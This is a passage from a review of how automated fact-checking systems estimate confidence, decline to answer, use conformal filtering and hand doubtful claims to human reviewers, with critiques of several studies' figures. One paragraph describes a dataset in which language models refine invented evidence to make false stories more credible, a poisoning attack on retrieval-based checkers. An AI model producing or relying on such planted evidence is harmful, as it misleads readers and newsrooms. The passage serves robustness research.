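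Search sometimes helps models judge confidence. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Models that could search got 89.3% right, compared with 48.7% for models that only reasoned. However, the models weren't judging their own verdicts, and a search may simply find the experts' rating. In forecasting, *TimeSeek* (2026) found that search helped with economics and sports but often made no difference or did harm in politics and in science and technology.

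Some systems have a separate verdict for conflicting evidence, but they rarely use it correctly. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), no system scored above 0.22 on that label, while the best scored 0.73 on supported claims and 0.83 on refuted ones. The study suggests that the label's definition is too vague, which may partly explain the low scores. Another option is to keep the ordinary verdicts and explain why confidence is low. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes CLUE, a method that traces low confidence to the passages that disagree with the claim or with each other, so an editor could check those passages instead of starting again.

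Someone can also plant false evidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) points out that most fact-checking research assumes clean sources, although corrupted ones affect the verdict. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) introduces a collection of 4,800 false stories, each with three pieces of invented evidence. Language models revise this evidence over five rounds to make it more credible, sometimes adding dates or the names of well-known news outlets. A confidence score that measures how well the evidence supports a verdict would tend to rise with each round.

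*Attacks by Content* (2025) recommends checking a database of earlier fact-checks, because people often repeat misleading claims. This doesn't help with claims nobody has checked yet.

### R2VC: confidence built from the evidence

R2VC, which Dixit and Pandey published in September 2026, has separate stages for finding evidence, reaching a verdict and estimating confidence:

1. **Retrieve.** A keyword search and a search by meaning each rank paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the system merges the two lists.
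2. **Reason.** A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model writes 16 candidate answers, each based on a random subset of the paragraphs. An answer contains a verdict, a short reason and citations.
3. **Verify.** A separate model judges whether the paragraphs support or contradict the claim, and the system uses its judgments to score the candidates.
4. **Calibrate.** A logistic regression, fitted on 10,000 labelled claims, turns seven features of the chosen answer into a confidence.

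The seven features are the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the verifier's score, the share of candidates with the same verdict, the number of paragraphs used, the length of the reason, whether the verifier's own label agrees with the verdict, and whether the citations point to the most supportive paragraphs.

On FEVER, the full system was right on 84.7% of claims, compared with 74.5% for the base model. Calibration error barely changed, from 0.0143 to 0.0125. The other rows show results for the system with one part removed.

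| Version | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 74.5% | 0.095 | 0.0143 |
| Full R2VC | 84.7% | 0.083 | 0.0125 |
| Without training on preferred answers | 83.0% | 0.091 | 0.0138 |
| One candidate instead of 16 | 78.8% | 0.088 | 0.0133 |
| Without the calibrator | 77.5% | 0.161 | 0.0312 |
| Without the verifier's selection | 76.2% | 0.093 | 0.0140 |

Removing the verifier's selection lowers R2VC's accuracy by 8.5 percentage points but hardly changes its calibration error. The calibrator affects both accuracy and calibration error, because R2VC also uses confidence to choose among candidates and to change doubtful verdicts to "uncertain".

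There is reason to treat the calibration figures with caution, because R2VC's three results on VitaminC, a second set of Wikipedia claims, can't describe the same predictions. R2VC has an accuracy of 99.78%, a calibration error of 0.0077 and a Brier score of 0.073. If the first two figures are right, average confidence must be at least 0.99, and the Brier score can't be higher than about 0.012.

The published formula for the verifier's score is also puzzling. It adds points for evidence that supports the claim and subtracts points for evidence that contradicts it, so a correct "false" verdict with strong evidence would score around zero. R2VC changes any verdict with a score below 0.55 to "uncertain", which would remove nearly all its "false" verdicts. The code probably scores how well the evidence supports the verdict, not the claim, since R2VC could hardly reach 84.7% otherwise.

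Dixit and Pandey also sorted 250 of the system's mistakes by cause. Failed retrieval caused the most, mostly because the system had found a page about the wrong person or thing, and these mistakes had the highest confidence. This is partly because none of the calibrator's seven features tests whether the page is about the right subject. If the page describes someone else with the same name, the paragraphs can still seem to support the verdict, the candidates can all agree and the citations can match.

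Checking how much wording the evidence shares with the claim can catch obvious mismatches. *MedFabric* (2026) tested a detector of false medical statements, giving it the right passage half the time and a wrong one otherwise. When the detector declined to answer cases where the question and passage shared little wording, F1 on the remaining cases rose from 61.0 to 74.2. The wrong passages were easy to spot because their average similarity was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the right ones. A page about a different person with the same name would share much more of the claim's wording, so this check could miss it.

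Evidence about the right subject can also mislead. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, checked models' statements against scientific databases. Their checker flagged 116 band gap values (an electronic property) as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental results. The checker was wrong because the database listed theoretical calculations, which give lower values. A checker could likewise reject a correct claim about unemployment if it compared the claim with a figure that uses a different definition.

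Better retrieval won't remove every mistake. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the system found the complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims, and it had that evidence when it made 56 of its 62 errors on such claims. In many of them, it declined to decide although the evidence was sufficient. This test made the evidence easy to find, while R2VC has to search all of Wikipedia, which probably explains most of the difference. Before deciding which stage to fix, a developer needs to record whether the system had the right evidence.

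### From separate verdicts to one score

To combine the verdicts on a text, the system first has to convert each confidence into a probability that the claim is true. Suppose it judges three claims true and one false, each with confidence 0.9. The average confidence is 0.9, but the claim judged false has a 0.1 chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.07, so the system can report with confidence 0.93 that the text contains an error.

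Claims in one text are seldom independent, because several may rest on the same source. Whatever the dependence, the chance that all of them are true lies between two limits:

1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that claim i is true, and a negative lower limit counts as zero. For four claims at 0.9, the range is 0.6 to 0.9. If all four depend on one article, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the answer moves towards 0.9. Abbasli and colleagues combine claim scores with the mean or the minimum. As an estimate that the whole text is true, the minimum is the most optimistic value possible, and the mean can be higher still.

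Small calibration errors also grow when the system multiplies probabilities. If it gives each of ten independent claims a 0.9 probability of being true, but such claims are true only 85% of the time, it will calculate a 0.35 chance that all ten are true when the actual chance is 0.20. Conformal filtering, which the next section covers, removes doubtful claims until the rest meet an error limit, so it doesn't need a score for the whole text.

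Polat and colleagues use a simpler combined score, the share of a response's checked claims that agree with the databases. Its calibration error was 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the models' stated confidence, and Platt scaling reduced the score's error to 0.060. The score leaves out any claim that the software fails to extract, so a response with one checked claim can only score 0 or 1, however many other claims it contains.

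Splitting a text into claims also gives a side detail the same weight as the main point. In a test of 52 chemistry tasks, an audit of 205 of the checker's flags found that 203 had no bearing on the final answer. Correcting the flagged claims did not improve accuracy, which was 83% before and 80% after. Accuracy rose to 90% when the researchers extended the checks to the quantity that the answer depended on. A fact-checker that confirms nine background details in a speech but misses the disputed statistic would have the same problem.

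## When should the system decline to give a verdict?

A fact-checking system can avoid some mistakes by declining to judge the claims on which its confidence is lowest. Each declined claim takes up a reviewer's time or goes without a verdict, so the developer has to decide how many answers to give up for each error avoided. The older name for this approach is "classification with a reject option". *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) calls it selective prediction and traces it to Chow's work in 1957.

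### Trading answers for errors

The simplest rule is to answer only when confidence is at or above a threshold t. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage(t) = verdicts with confidence of at least t / all claims

risk(t) = wrong verdicts with confidence of at least t / all verdicts with confidence of at least t

Risk is one minus selective accuracy. For the 100 verdicts in the section on measurement, there are three possible thresholds:

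| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong verdicts given | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100% | 28 | 28% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 19 | 24% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 10 | 20% |

Raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.95 avoids 18 errors but withholds 32 correct verdicts. A risk–coverage curve plots this trade-off for every threshold. A flat curve means declining the least confident claims doesn't make the remaining verdicts any more accurate.

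The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. In the example it is about 0.22. Random confidences would give 0.28, the overall error rate, and a perfect ranking would give 0.04. Like the Brier score, the AURC can be lower for a more accurate system even if its confidences are less informative.

The choice of confidence score can greatly change how many questions a system can answer within a given error limit. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school science questions. With an error limit of 10%, the model could answer 0.9% of the questions using the average log-probability of its answer, and 46.3% when asked to verify its own answer. On TruthfulQA, however, self-verification did worse than the summed log-probability. When 80% of the questions were answered,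 the error rates were 39.5% and 37.5% respectively. A developer therefore needs to compare scores on the kind of claims the system will check.

Risk is hardest to measure at the strict end of the curve, because the system gives few verdicts there. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting risk when the system has answered fewer than 50 items.

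### Missing evidence and an unsure model

An "uncertain" verdict can be a finding about the evidence or a refusal to answer. If a thorough search finds no record of an alleged meeting, "not enough evidence" may be the right verdict. The system can give it with high confidence, and a newsroom could publish it as a finding. If the system finds a relevant report but can't tell whether it refers to the same meeting, it has low confidence in any verdict and should pass the claim to a reviewer or another model.

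*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) distinguishes a verdict of "not enough information" from declining to give a verdict. Its system splits a scientific claim into conditions that must all hold, and a small language model compares each with the evidence. If the evidence contradicts any essential condition, the verdict is "refuted". If it supports all of them, the verdict is "supported". Otherwise, the verdict is "not enough information". The system then gives the verdict, whichever of the three it is, only if its confidence meets a separate threshold.

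The confidence score blurs this distinction again. It takes the difference between the strongest support and the strongest contradiction for each essential condition, then uses the largest difference, ignoring sign. If the evidence strongly supports one condition and doesn't mention the other, the verdict is "not enough information", but its confidence is high because of the condition that does have evidence. A difference near zero is also ambiguous, since it can mean no evidence or strong evidence on both sides.

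The paper's results give only limited support for its conclusion that abstention greatly reduces error. On SciFact, accuracy was about 40% with each of six language models. A version that always answered "not enough information" got 100%, and a version that had to choose true or false got 0%, so every claim in the test must have had "not enough information" as its correct label. Declining to judge the fifth of claims with the lowest confidence lowered the error rate from about 60% to 51%, but this result can't show how the method works on claims that the evidence settles.

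The other test, PubMedQA, consists of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe. Declining the fifth of questions on which each model was least confident raised the error rate on the rest for all six models, for example from 51.5% to 56.0% for GPT-4o-mini. The AURCs suggest that abstention helped only when the models declined many more questions.

### Do models decline when their confidence is low?

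A developer can let the model decide when to decline instead of applying a threshold. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether such decisions follow the model's confidence. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and got 63.7% right. When the same questions had a fifth option, to abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of them, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong.

GPT-4o's token probabilities from the first round, after temperature scaling, predicted when it would abstain much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and the change from one to the other was gradual.

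But the abstentions were only loosely related to confidence. GPT-4o withdrew more than half of its answers, and accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. Its corrected token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, as reported earlier. If the scores for right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, keeping the most confident 43% of the first-round answers should have given an accuracy of roughly 94%. A developer who can read token probabilities would probably get better results by applying a threshold to them than by letting the model decide when to abstain.

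The prompt may explain some of the unnecessary abstentions. Every question had a correct option, but the prompt included a warning that some might not, so GPT-4o could have abstained because it judged that no option was correct rather than because it was unsure.

To test whether low confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B as it responded to 500 questions. They added or subtracted the difference between its average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. As it abstained less, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

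This is good evidence that something in those activations controls abstention. It is less clear that this something is purely confidence. The researchers chose the two groups by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded that of the abstain option, so the change may have acted partly on the tendency to abstain itself.

In the last experiment, the prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it didn't follow the threshold exactly. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was about 46%, it abstained half the time. The fitted curve implies that with a threshold of 95%, it would abstain about 60% of the time even when its confidence was 100%.

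With no threshold in the prompt, abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82% in the four main models, while Llama 3.1 70B abstained only 4% of the time. The threshold instruction had little effect on Gemma until the researchers reworded it. A newsroom that writes "answer only if you are 95% sure" in a prompt therefore can't assume that the published verdicts will be 95% accurate.

### Evidence Chain Evaluation: six deferrals in 95 claims

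Yang tested Evidence Chain Evaluation, the tool-using fact-checker described in the first section. The system decides for itself when to decline, which it does by returning a third verdict, "uncertain". The July 2026 study used 95 claims, 57 true and 38 false, on subjects including science, history, medicine and common misconceptions. GPT-5.4 checked them in four ways.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Calibration error | Brier score | AURC |
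|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 92 | 3 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Reasoning first | 92 | 3 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Plain search | 93 | 2 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| Evidence Chain Evaluation | 87 | 2 | 6 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.018 |

Evidence Chain Evaluation answered 89 of the 95 claims and got 87 right, a selective accuracy of 97.8%. Plain search answered all 95 and got 93 right, or 97.9%. Both made two errors, so abstention brought no measurable gain. At the costs used in the first section (20 for a wrong publication, 1 for a review), publishing every answer and reviewing the unanswered claims would cost 40 with plain search and 46 with Evidence Chain Evaluation.

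Plain search made only two errors in total, so it must have judged at least four of the six deferred claims correctly. Three of the six were true and three were false, so an "uncertain" verdict did not indicate whether a claim was true.

The system had tagged five of the six deferred claims as resting on web pages, news or forums, so Yang interprets the deferrals as caution about weak evidence. But the system gave most of the 95 claims that tag, so five out of six may just be the usual share. The system also assigns the tags itself, and nobody checked them independently.

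The test is too small to show whether abstention helps. Two errors in 89 answers are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.3% to 8%, and the range for plain search is nearly the same. Detecting a drop in the error rate from 2% to 1% would take more than 2,000 claims per system. The claims were also easy for GPT-5.4, which got 97% right without tools, so there were few errors for abstention to prevent.

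The AURC figures are just as fragile. Yang describes plain search as the best on this measure, but the direct answers have a lower AURC despite making one more error. Moving a single error from 90th to 40th place in the confidence ranking would raise the AURC by about 0.009, more than the gap between those two methods. Counting "uncertain" verdicts as errors also worsens the figure for Evidence Chain Evaluation.

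### When almost every verdict has top confidence

A confidence threshold has little effect if hardly any verdicts fall below it. *CornellNLP at CheckThat! 2025* (Duesterwald, Arora and Cardie, 2025) describes an entry in a shared task on labelling numerical claims true, false or conflicting. The team prompted GPT-4o-mini to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 on 100 development claims. Macro F1, which averages performance over the three labels, was 0.411 on all the claims and 0.524 on those rated 5.

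The final system used GPT-4 Turbo's label unless the model's rating was below 5, in which case it used the label from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. This is a form of deferral, with a second model in place of the human reviewer. But GPT-4 Turbo gave the top rating to at least 96% of the 3,510 test claims, so the system rarely deferred. The replacements produced about 16 more right answers, which shows that the low ratings did identify some wrong verdicts, but accuracy rose only from 65.6% to 66.0%, and macro F1 fell slightly.

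The prompt defined a rating of 5 as 100% sure. Given the overall accuracy, at most about 68% of the verdicts rated 5 can have been right. A newsroom that published only those verdicts would have reviewed almost nothing, and about one in three of the verdicts it published would have been wrong.

Handing claims to a second model works best where that model is known to be better. Hao and colleagues calibrate a small model and a large one, then group labelled questions by the small model's confidence. A new question goes to the large model only if the large model has a clear advantage in that question's confidence group. This saves computation, but a person still needs to check claims that both models find hard.

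### Certified deferral

A threshold that gives a 10% error rate on labelled claims may do worse on new ones, partly because the developer picked it for its good result. Shen corrects for this with a procedure called certified deferral:

1. Take a set of labelled questions (200 in the study) and list the possible thresholds.
2. For each threshold, count the answers at or above it, n, and the errors among them, k.
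3. Find the highest error rate that is still plausible given k errors in n answers.
4. Use the lowest threshold at which this upper limit stays within the permitted error rate. If there is none, defer everything.

The upper limit U in step 3 is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would be very unlikely:

P(k or fewer errors in n answers, if the error rate is U) = δ / number of thresholds

With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the true error rate above the chosen threshold does not exceed the permitted rate. Dividing δ by the number of thresholds corrects for choosing among them.

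The procedure is strict. If the permitted error rate is 10% and the system answers all 200 labelled questions, it can make at most 12 errors with one fixed threshold, or at most 8 with 20 thresholds to choose from.

Shen applied it to the 22 pairs of model and question set from the tests of temperature scaling. At a permitted error rate of 20%, only three passed:

| Model and questions | Coverage | Error rate on new questions |
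|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, school science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a 10% error limit, none passed, even though Qwen2.5-14B got 91.8% of the science questions right. A reliable system can therefore fail because there are too few labelled examples. If a newsroom permits 5% errors and tests one fixed threshold on 400 labelled verdicts, a fact-checker that is right 97% of the time would have only a slightly better than even chance of passing.

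The certificate applies only to claims like the labelled ones. When Shen applied the thresholds from the science questions to TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible verdicts instead of choosing between one verdict and none. It works with any model that gives a score to each label:

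1. Collect labelled claims that played no part in training the model.
2. Score each claim by how badly the model did on it. A common score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label.
3. Sort the scores and find the cutoff. With n claims and an error target α, the cutoff is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new claim, score every label in the same way and return all labels at or below the cutoff.

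With 99 labelled claims and a 10% error target, k = 100 × 0.9, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.70. The system then returns every label with a probability of at least 0.30:

| True | False | Not enough evidence | Verdicts returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | True |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | True, not enough evidence |
| 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | All three |

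The third result is in effect an abstention. The second is more useful, because an editor learns that "false" is unlikely.

The set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, on average. If the new claim comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will return larger sets.

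In papers, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the correct label, not the share of claims a system answers. The guarantee is also an average over many possible sets of labelled claims. With one particular set of 99 claims, the true coverage is usually between about 83% and 95%.

The guarantee doesn't specify how often a single-label verdict is right. Suppose the system returns all three labels for 60 claims out of 100 and a single label for the other 40, of which 10 are wrong. The correct label is in 90 of the 100 sets, which meets the guarantee, but a newsroom that published the 40 single-label verdicts would be wrong on a quarter of them. Certified deferral directly limits the error rate among published verdicts, so it is better suited to deciding which verdicts to publish.

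In *Conformal Prediction for Complex Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, Nechita (2026) applied the method to more than 10,000 claims that the US site PolitiFact had rated on a six-level scale. With a 10% error target, two small open models usually returned sets of ratings that included both true and false ones. When the models could read PolitiFact's own article on the claim, the sets became small enough to help a human fact-checker. But a newsroom checking a new claim won't have such an article, which already contains the fact-checker's reasoning.

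### Filtering the claims in a long text

For long texts, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use the same idea to remove doubtful claims. Their system splits a text into claims and scores each one, for example by how often it appears in five other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a labelled text has five claims:

| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
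|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The cutoff for this text has to be just above 0.6, since anything lower lets in a false claim. This cutoff also removes the correct claim at 0.4. The developer finds the safe cutoff for each labelled text and sorts the cutoffs. With 99 texts and a 10% error target, the 90th smallest becomes the cutoff for new texts. On average, at least 90% of the filtered texts will contain no false claims.

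Mohri and Hashimoto tested this filter on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets and did the fact-checking themselves. In the biographies, the share of texts with no false claims rose from less than a third to about 80%, and the filter removed about half of the claims. On questions people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed a quarter of the claims. The filter removed a precise birth date and three supposed award nominations from a biography of a Canadian journalist but kept the outline of the career.

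An 80% target still leaves a false claim in one text out of five, and the share is higher for some subjects than for others. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, tested texts on eight subjects with that target. When they filtered all of Gemma 3 12B's texts with one cutoff, 88% of those about films were free of false claims, but only 65% of those about artworks were.

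Their method predicts from the prompt how strict the cutoff needs to be, and it brought every subject to between 78% and 81%. Earlier work by Cherian and colleagues, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) summarises, gives guarantees for groups of prompts that the developer defines in advance.

Filtering lost much more information than in the GPT-4 tests. With either kind of cutoff, the filter removed about 80% of the correct claims and left an average of four or five claims per text. The less reliably the score separates true claims from false ones, the more true claims the filter has to remove to meet its target.

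Removing claims can also break an argument, because a later step may make no sense without an earlier one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to this kind of reasoning.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering when the model has reference documents. At strict targets, the filter often removed every claim. An empty text contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. The paper recommends reporting how many texts still contain claims.

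The share of error-free texts can fall well below the target when the new texts differ from the labelled ones. This happened in a test that replaced some true claims in the new texts with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the labelled texts restored the guarantee, but many more texts then came out empty. A newsroom would also have to know that proportion in advance, which is unlikely if someone is planting the false claims.

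## Do people judge claims better when a model's confidence guides them?

A confidence score can guide people in two ways. Software can use it to choose which claims a person checks, or an interface can show it next to the verdict to help readers decide how far to trust the verdict. There is good evidence that choosing claims by confidence improves accuracy, but much less evidence that people make good use of a score they can see.

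### Sending the least confident cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) tested both uses on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to users. Three trained raters had marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the correct answer.

The checking model, a fine-tuned version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes and gave a label. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33. The most common label became the verdict, and the share of outputs with that label became the confidence score. These scores were fairly well calibrated.

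Next, 475 members of the public checked the same sentences without help, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 80.6%, while the model was right 87.7% of the time. The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority vote, which is also below the model's accuracy.

The researchers then kept the model's verdict for sentences where its confidence was above 0.62 and used the majority vote for the other 280. The middle row below is calculated from the other two.

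| Model's confidence | Sentences | Model right | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The combined verdicts were 89.3% correct, because people did better than the model on the sentences where it was least confident. If people had checked every sentence, the verdicts would have been less accurate than the model's alone.

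The gain amounts to about 30 more correct verdicts. At the raters' average speed of 25 sentences an hour, checking the 280 sentences took roughly 60 hours, or two hours for each extra correct verdict. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure it. But a range of thresholds up to about 0.74 also beat the model, so the result didn't depend on one particular threshold.

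These reviewers made many mistakes, whereas the publishing rule in the first section assumed a reviewer who is always right. If the reviewer is right with probability h, a review costs R + (1 − h) × W on average, and publishing is cheaper when

c > h − R/W.

With W = 20, R = 1 and h = 0.713, the threshold is about 0.66 instead of 0.95. These reviewers would make a verdict at 0.70 no safer to publish, but it still isn't safe, so the newsroom needs better reviewers. With a reviewer who is right 98% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.93.

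### What reviewers should see

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the model could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They compared ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the model's output. These are the average accuracies of individual ratings on the 280 least confident sentences:

| What people saw | All 280 | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
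|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Search results with quoted evidence were the only help that clearly raised overall accuracy. They raised it when the model's verdict was right and did not measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong.

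Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the model was right, but it made people much less accurate when the model was wrong. This is over-reliance, where people accept wrong advice about claims they would have judged better on their own. Showing people arguments for both verdicts avoided over-reliance but didn't raise accuracy.

A verdict with a confidence score and no evidence also caused over-reliance. The score itself may not have been the cause, because people who saw the full output over-relied on it with or without a score. But the score didn't prevent over-reliance, even though the interface explained it as the chance that the output had led the model to the right verdict. Every score on these sentences was 62% or lower, so people were following verdicts presented as doubtful. A bonus for accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance in the group that saw the full output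 without a score.

Even someone who understood the scores perfectly would have gained little from them. The researchers had already used most of the information in the scores to pick the least confident sentences, so the remaining scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.62. A person who is right 67% of the time gains nothing from following a model that is right 60% of the time, unless they can tell which of their own judgments are weak. Quoted evidence is more useful because it gives the person something new to check.

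### The effect of practice

In a larger round, 264 people used the search results and quoted evidence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the accuracy of the combined verdicts from 89.3% to 91.3%. However, people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so some of this gain may have come from practice.

A later round suggests that practice did matter. Unassisted individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and these were the results for the combined verdicts:

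| Help for people checking the least confident sentences | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| Full output with verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a clear difference, and the full output now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Sending the least confident cases to people still helped, since all three combinations were more accurate than the model alone, which scored 87.7%.

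The study didn't test professional fact-checkers, who may resemble the practised raters more than the new ones. A newsroom should therefore test an assistant on its own staff and repeat the test as they gain experience.

### A certainty score next to the evidence

People can respond to a certainty score even when it doesn't indicate which verdicts are right. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 208 people judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking sites. They saw each verdict with a certainty percentage and could open two evidence documents. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

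| Verdicts | Share of the time people used them |
|---|---|
| Correct | 73.4% |
| Incorrect | 35.7% |
| High certainty | 62.6% |
| Low certainty | 46.5% |

The researchers had balanced the claims so that half of the high-certainty verdicts and half of the low-certainty verdicts were wrong. People therefore couldn't use the score to tell whether a verdict was correct, yet they used the verdict 16 percentage points more often when certainty was high. They must have told correct verdicts from incorrect ones in some other way, most likely from the evidence. They reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the certainty score in 31%.

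Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty, but neither clearly changed how often they used the verdict. People who saw an explanation were less likely to open all the evidence: 55% to 57% did, compared with 83% of those who saw none. Everyone saw a certainty score, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without one.

The score was also easy to misread. In one example, the system called a claim false with 31% certainty. If 31% were the probability that the verdict was right, "true" would have been the better answer.

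The researchers calculated certainty from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model's probability is spread over the two verdicts. One common certainty score is 1 minus the entropy in bits. On that scale, a model that gives "false" a probability of about 0.81 has a certainty of 31%, so a reader could easily mistake a fairly confident verdict for a very doubtful one.

### Wrong verdicts and "unsure" verdicts

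An older chatbot shows how much harm unreliable verdicts can do. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some people also saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, which was good at spotting false headlines but rarely confirmed true ones:

| Headlines | Called true | Called false | Unsure |
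|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false | 0 | 18 | 2 |

The researchers measured how much more often people believed true headlines than false ones. ChatGPT's fact checks didn't increase this gap, while checks written by people increased it by 18 percentage points.

People's belief in true headlines fell by 13 points when ChatGPT wrongly called them false. Their belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT was unsure about them, and their willingness to share them rose by 10. ChatGPT was unsure about only two false headlines, so the subjects of those headlines may explain part of the effect.

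The wording may also have contributed, since ChatGPT's unsure answers often included phrases such as "It is possible that". But believing a headline more after an "unsure" verdict can be reasonable. ChatGPT was unsure about 15 headlines, and 13 were true, so anyone who knew its record should have taken "unsure" to mean that the headline was probably true. An "unsure" verdict is neutral only if the system gives it equally often to true and false claims.

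*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) is the closest test with a newer model. In two studies, 705 Americans discussed political headlines with chatbots that used GPT-5.1 and web search. The chatbots correctly judged 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. People rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation, and the table shows the average change.

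| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

These chatbots helped people more than ChatGPT 3.5 did because they were right far more often, especially about true headlines. People still tended to follow the chatbots' mistakes. A wrong "false" verdict reduced trust in a true headline about as much as a correct "true" verdict raised it. The researchers also gave each chatbot a left-wing or right-wing slant, but these effects changed little when the slant clashed with the user's politics.

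The "unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines, the opposite of what DeVerna and colleagues found for "unsure" verdicts. Readers may take an "unverifiable" verdict that follows a web search as a sign that the headline is false, and "it is possible" as partial support. The studies also differ in their models, headlines and measures, so the wording may not explain the opposite results. A newsroom would need to test how its own readers interpret such a label.

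### Confident and hesitant wording

Many chatbots express confidence in words instead of numbers, and the tone affects how much people change their minds. For Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 people rated how strongly they believed factual claims and agreed with opinions, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read an AI response and rated the claim or opinion again. The researchers had used a language model to write each response in three tones:

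| Tone | Average movement towards the AI's position |
|---|---|
| Hesitant | 10.6 points |
| Neutral | 15.6 points |
| Very confident | 13.2 points |

Very confident wording shifted people's views more than hesitant wording but less than a neutral tone. It wasn't clearly more likely than hesitant wording to make them switch sides.

The AI was always right about the factual claims, and people's accuracy on these rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its responses. A hesitant tone therefore hurts when the answer is right, because it makes people less likely to correct their own mistakes. The experiment can't show whether hesitant wording protects people from wrong answers, because the AI gave none on the factual claims. People misread which side the AI was on in about 10% of all responses.

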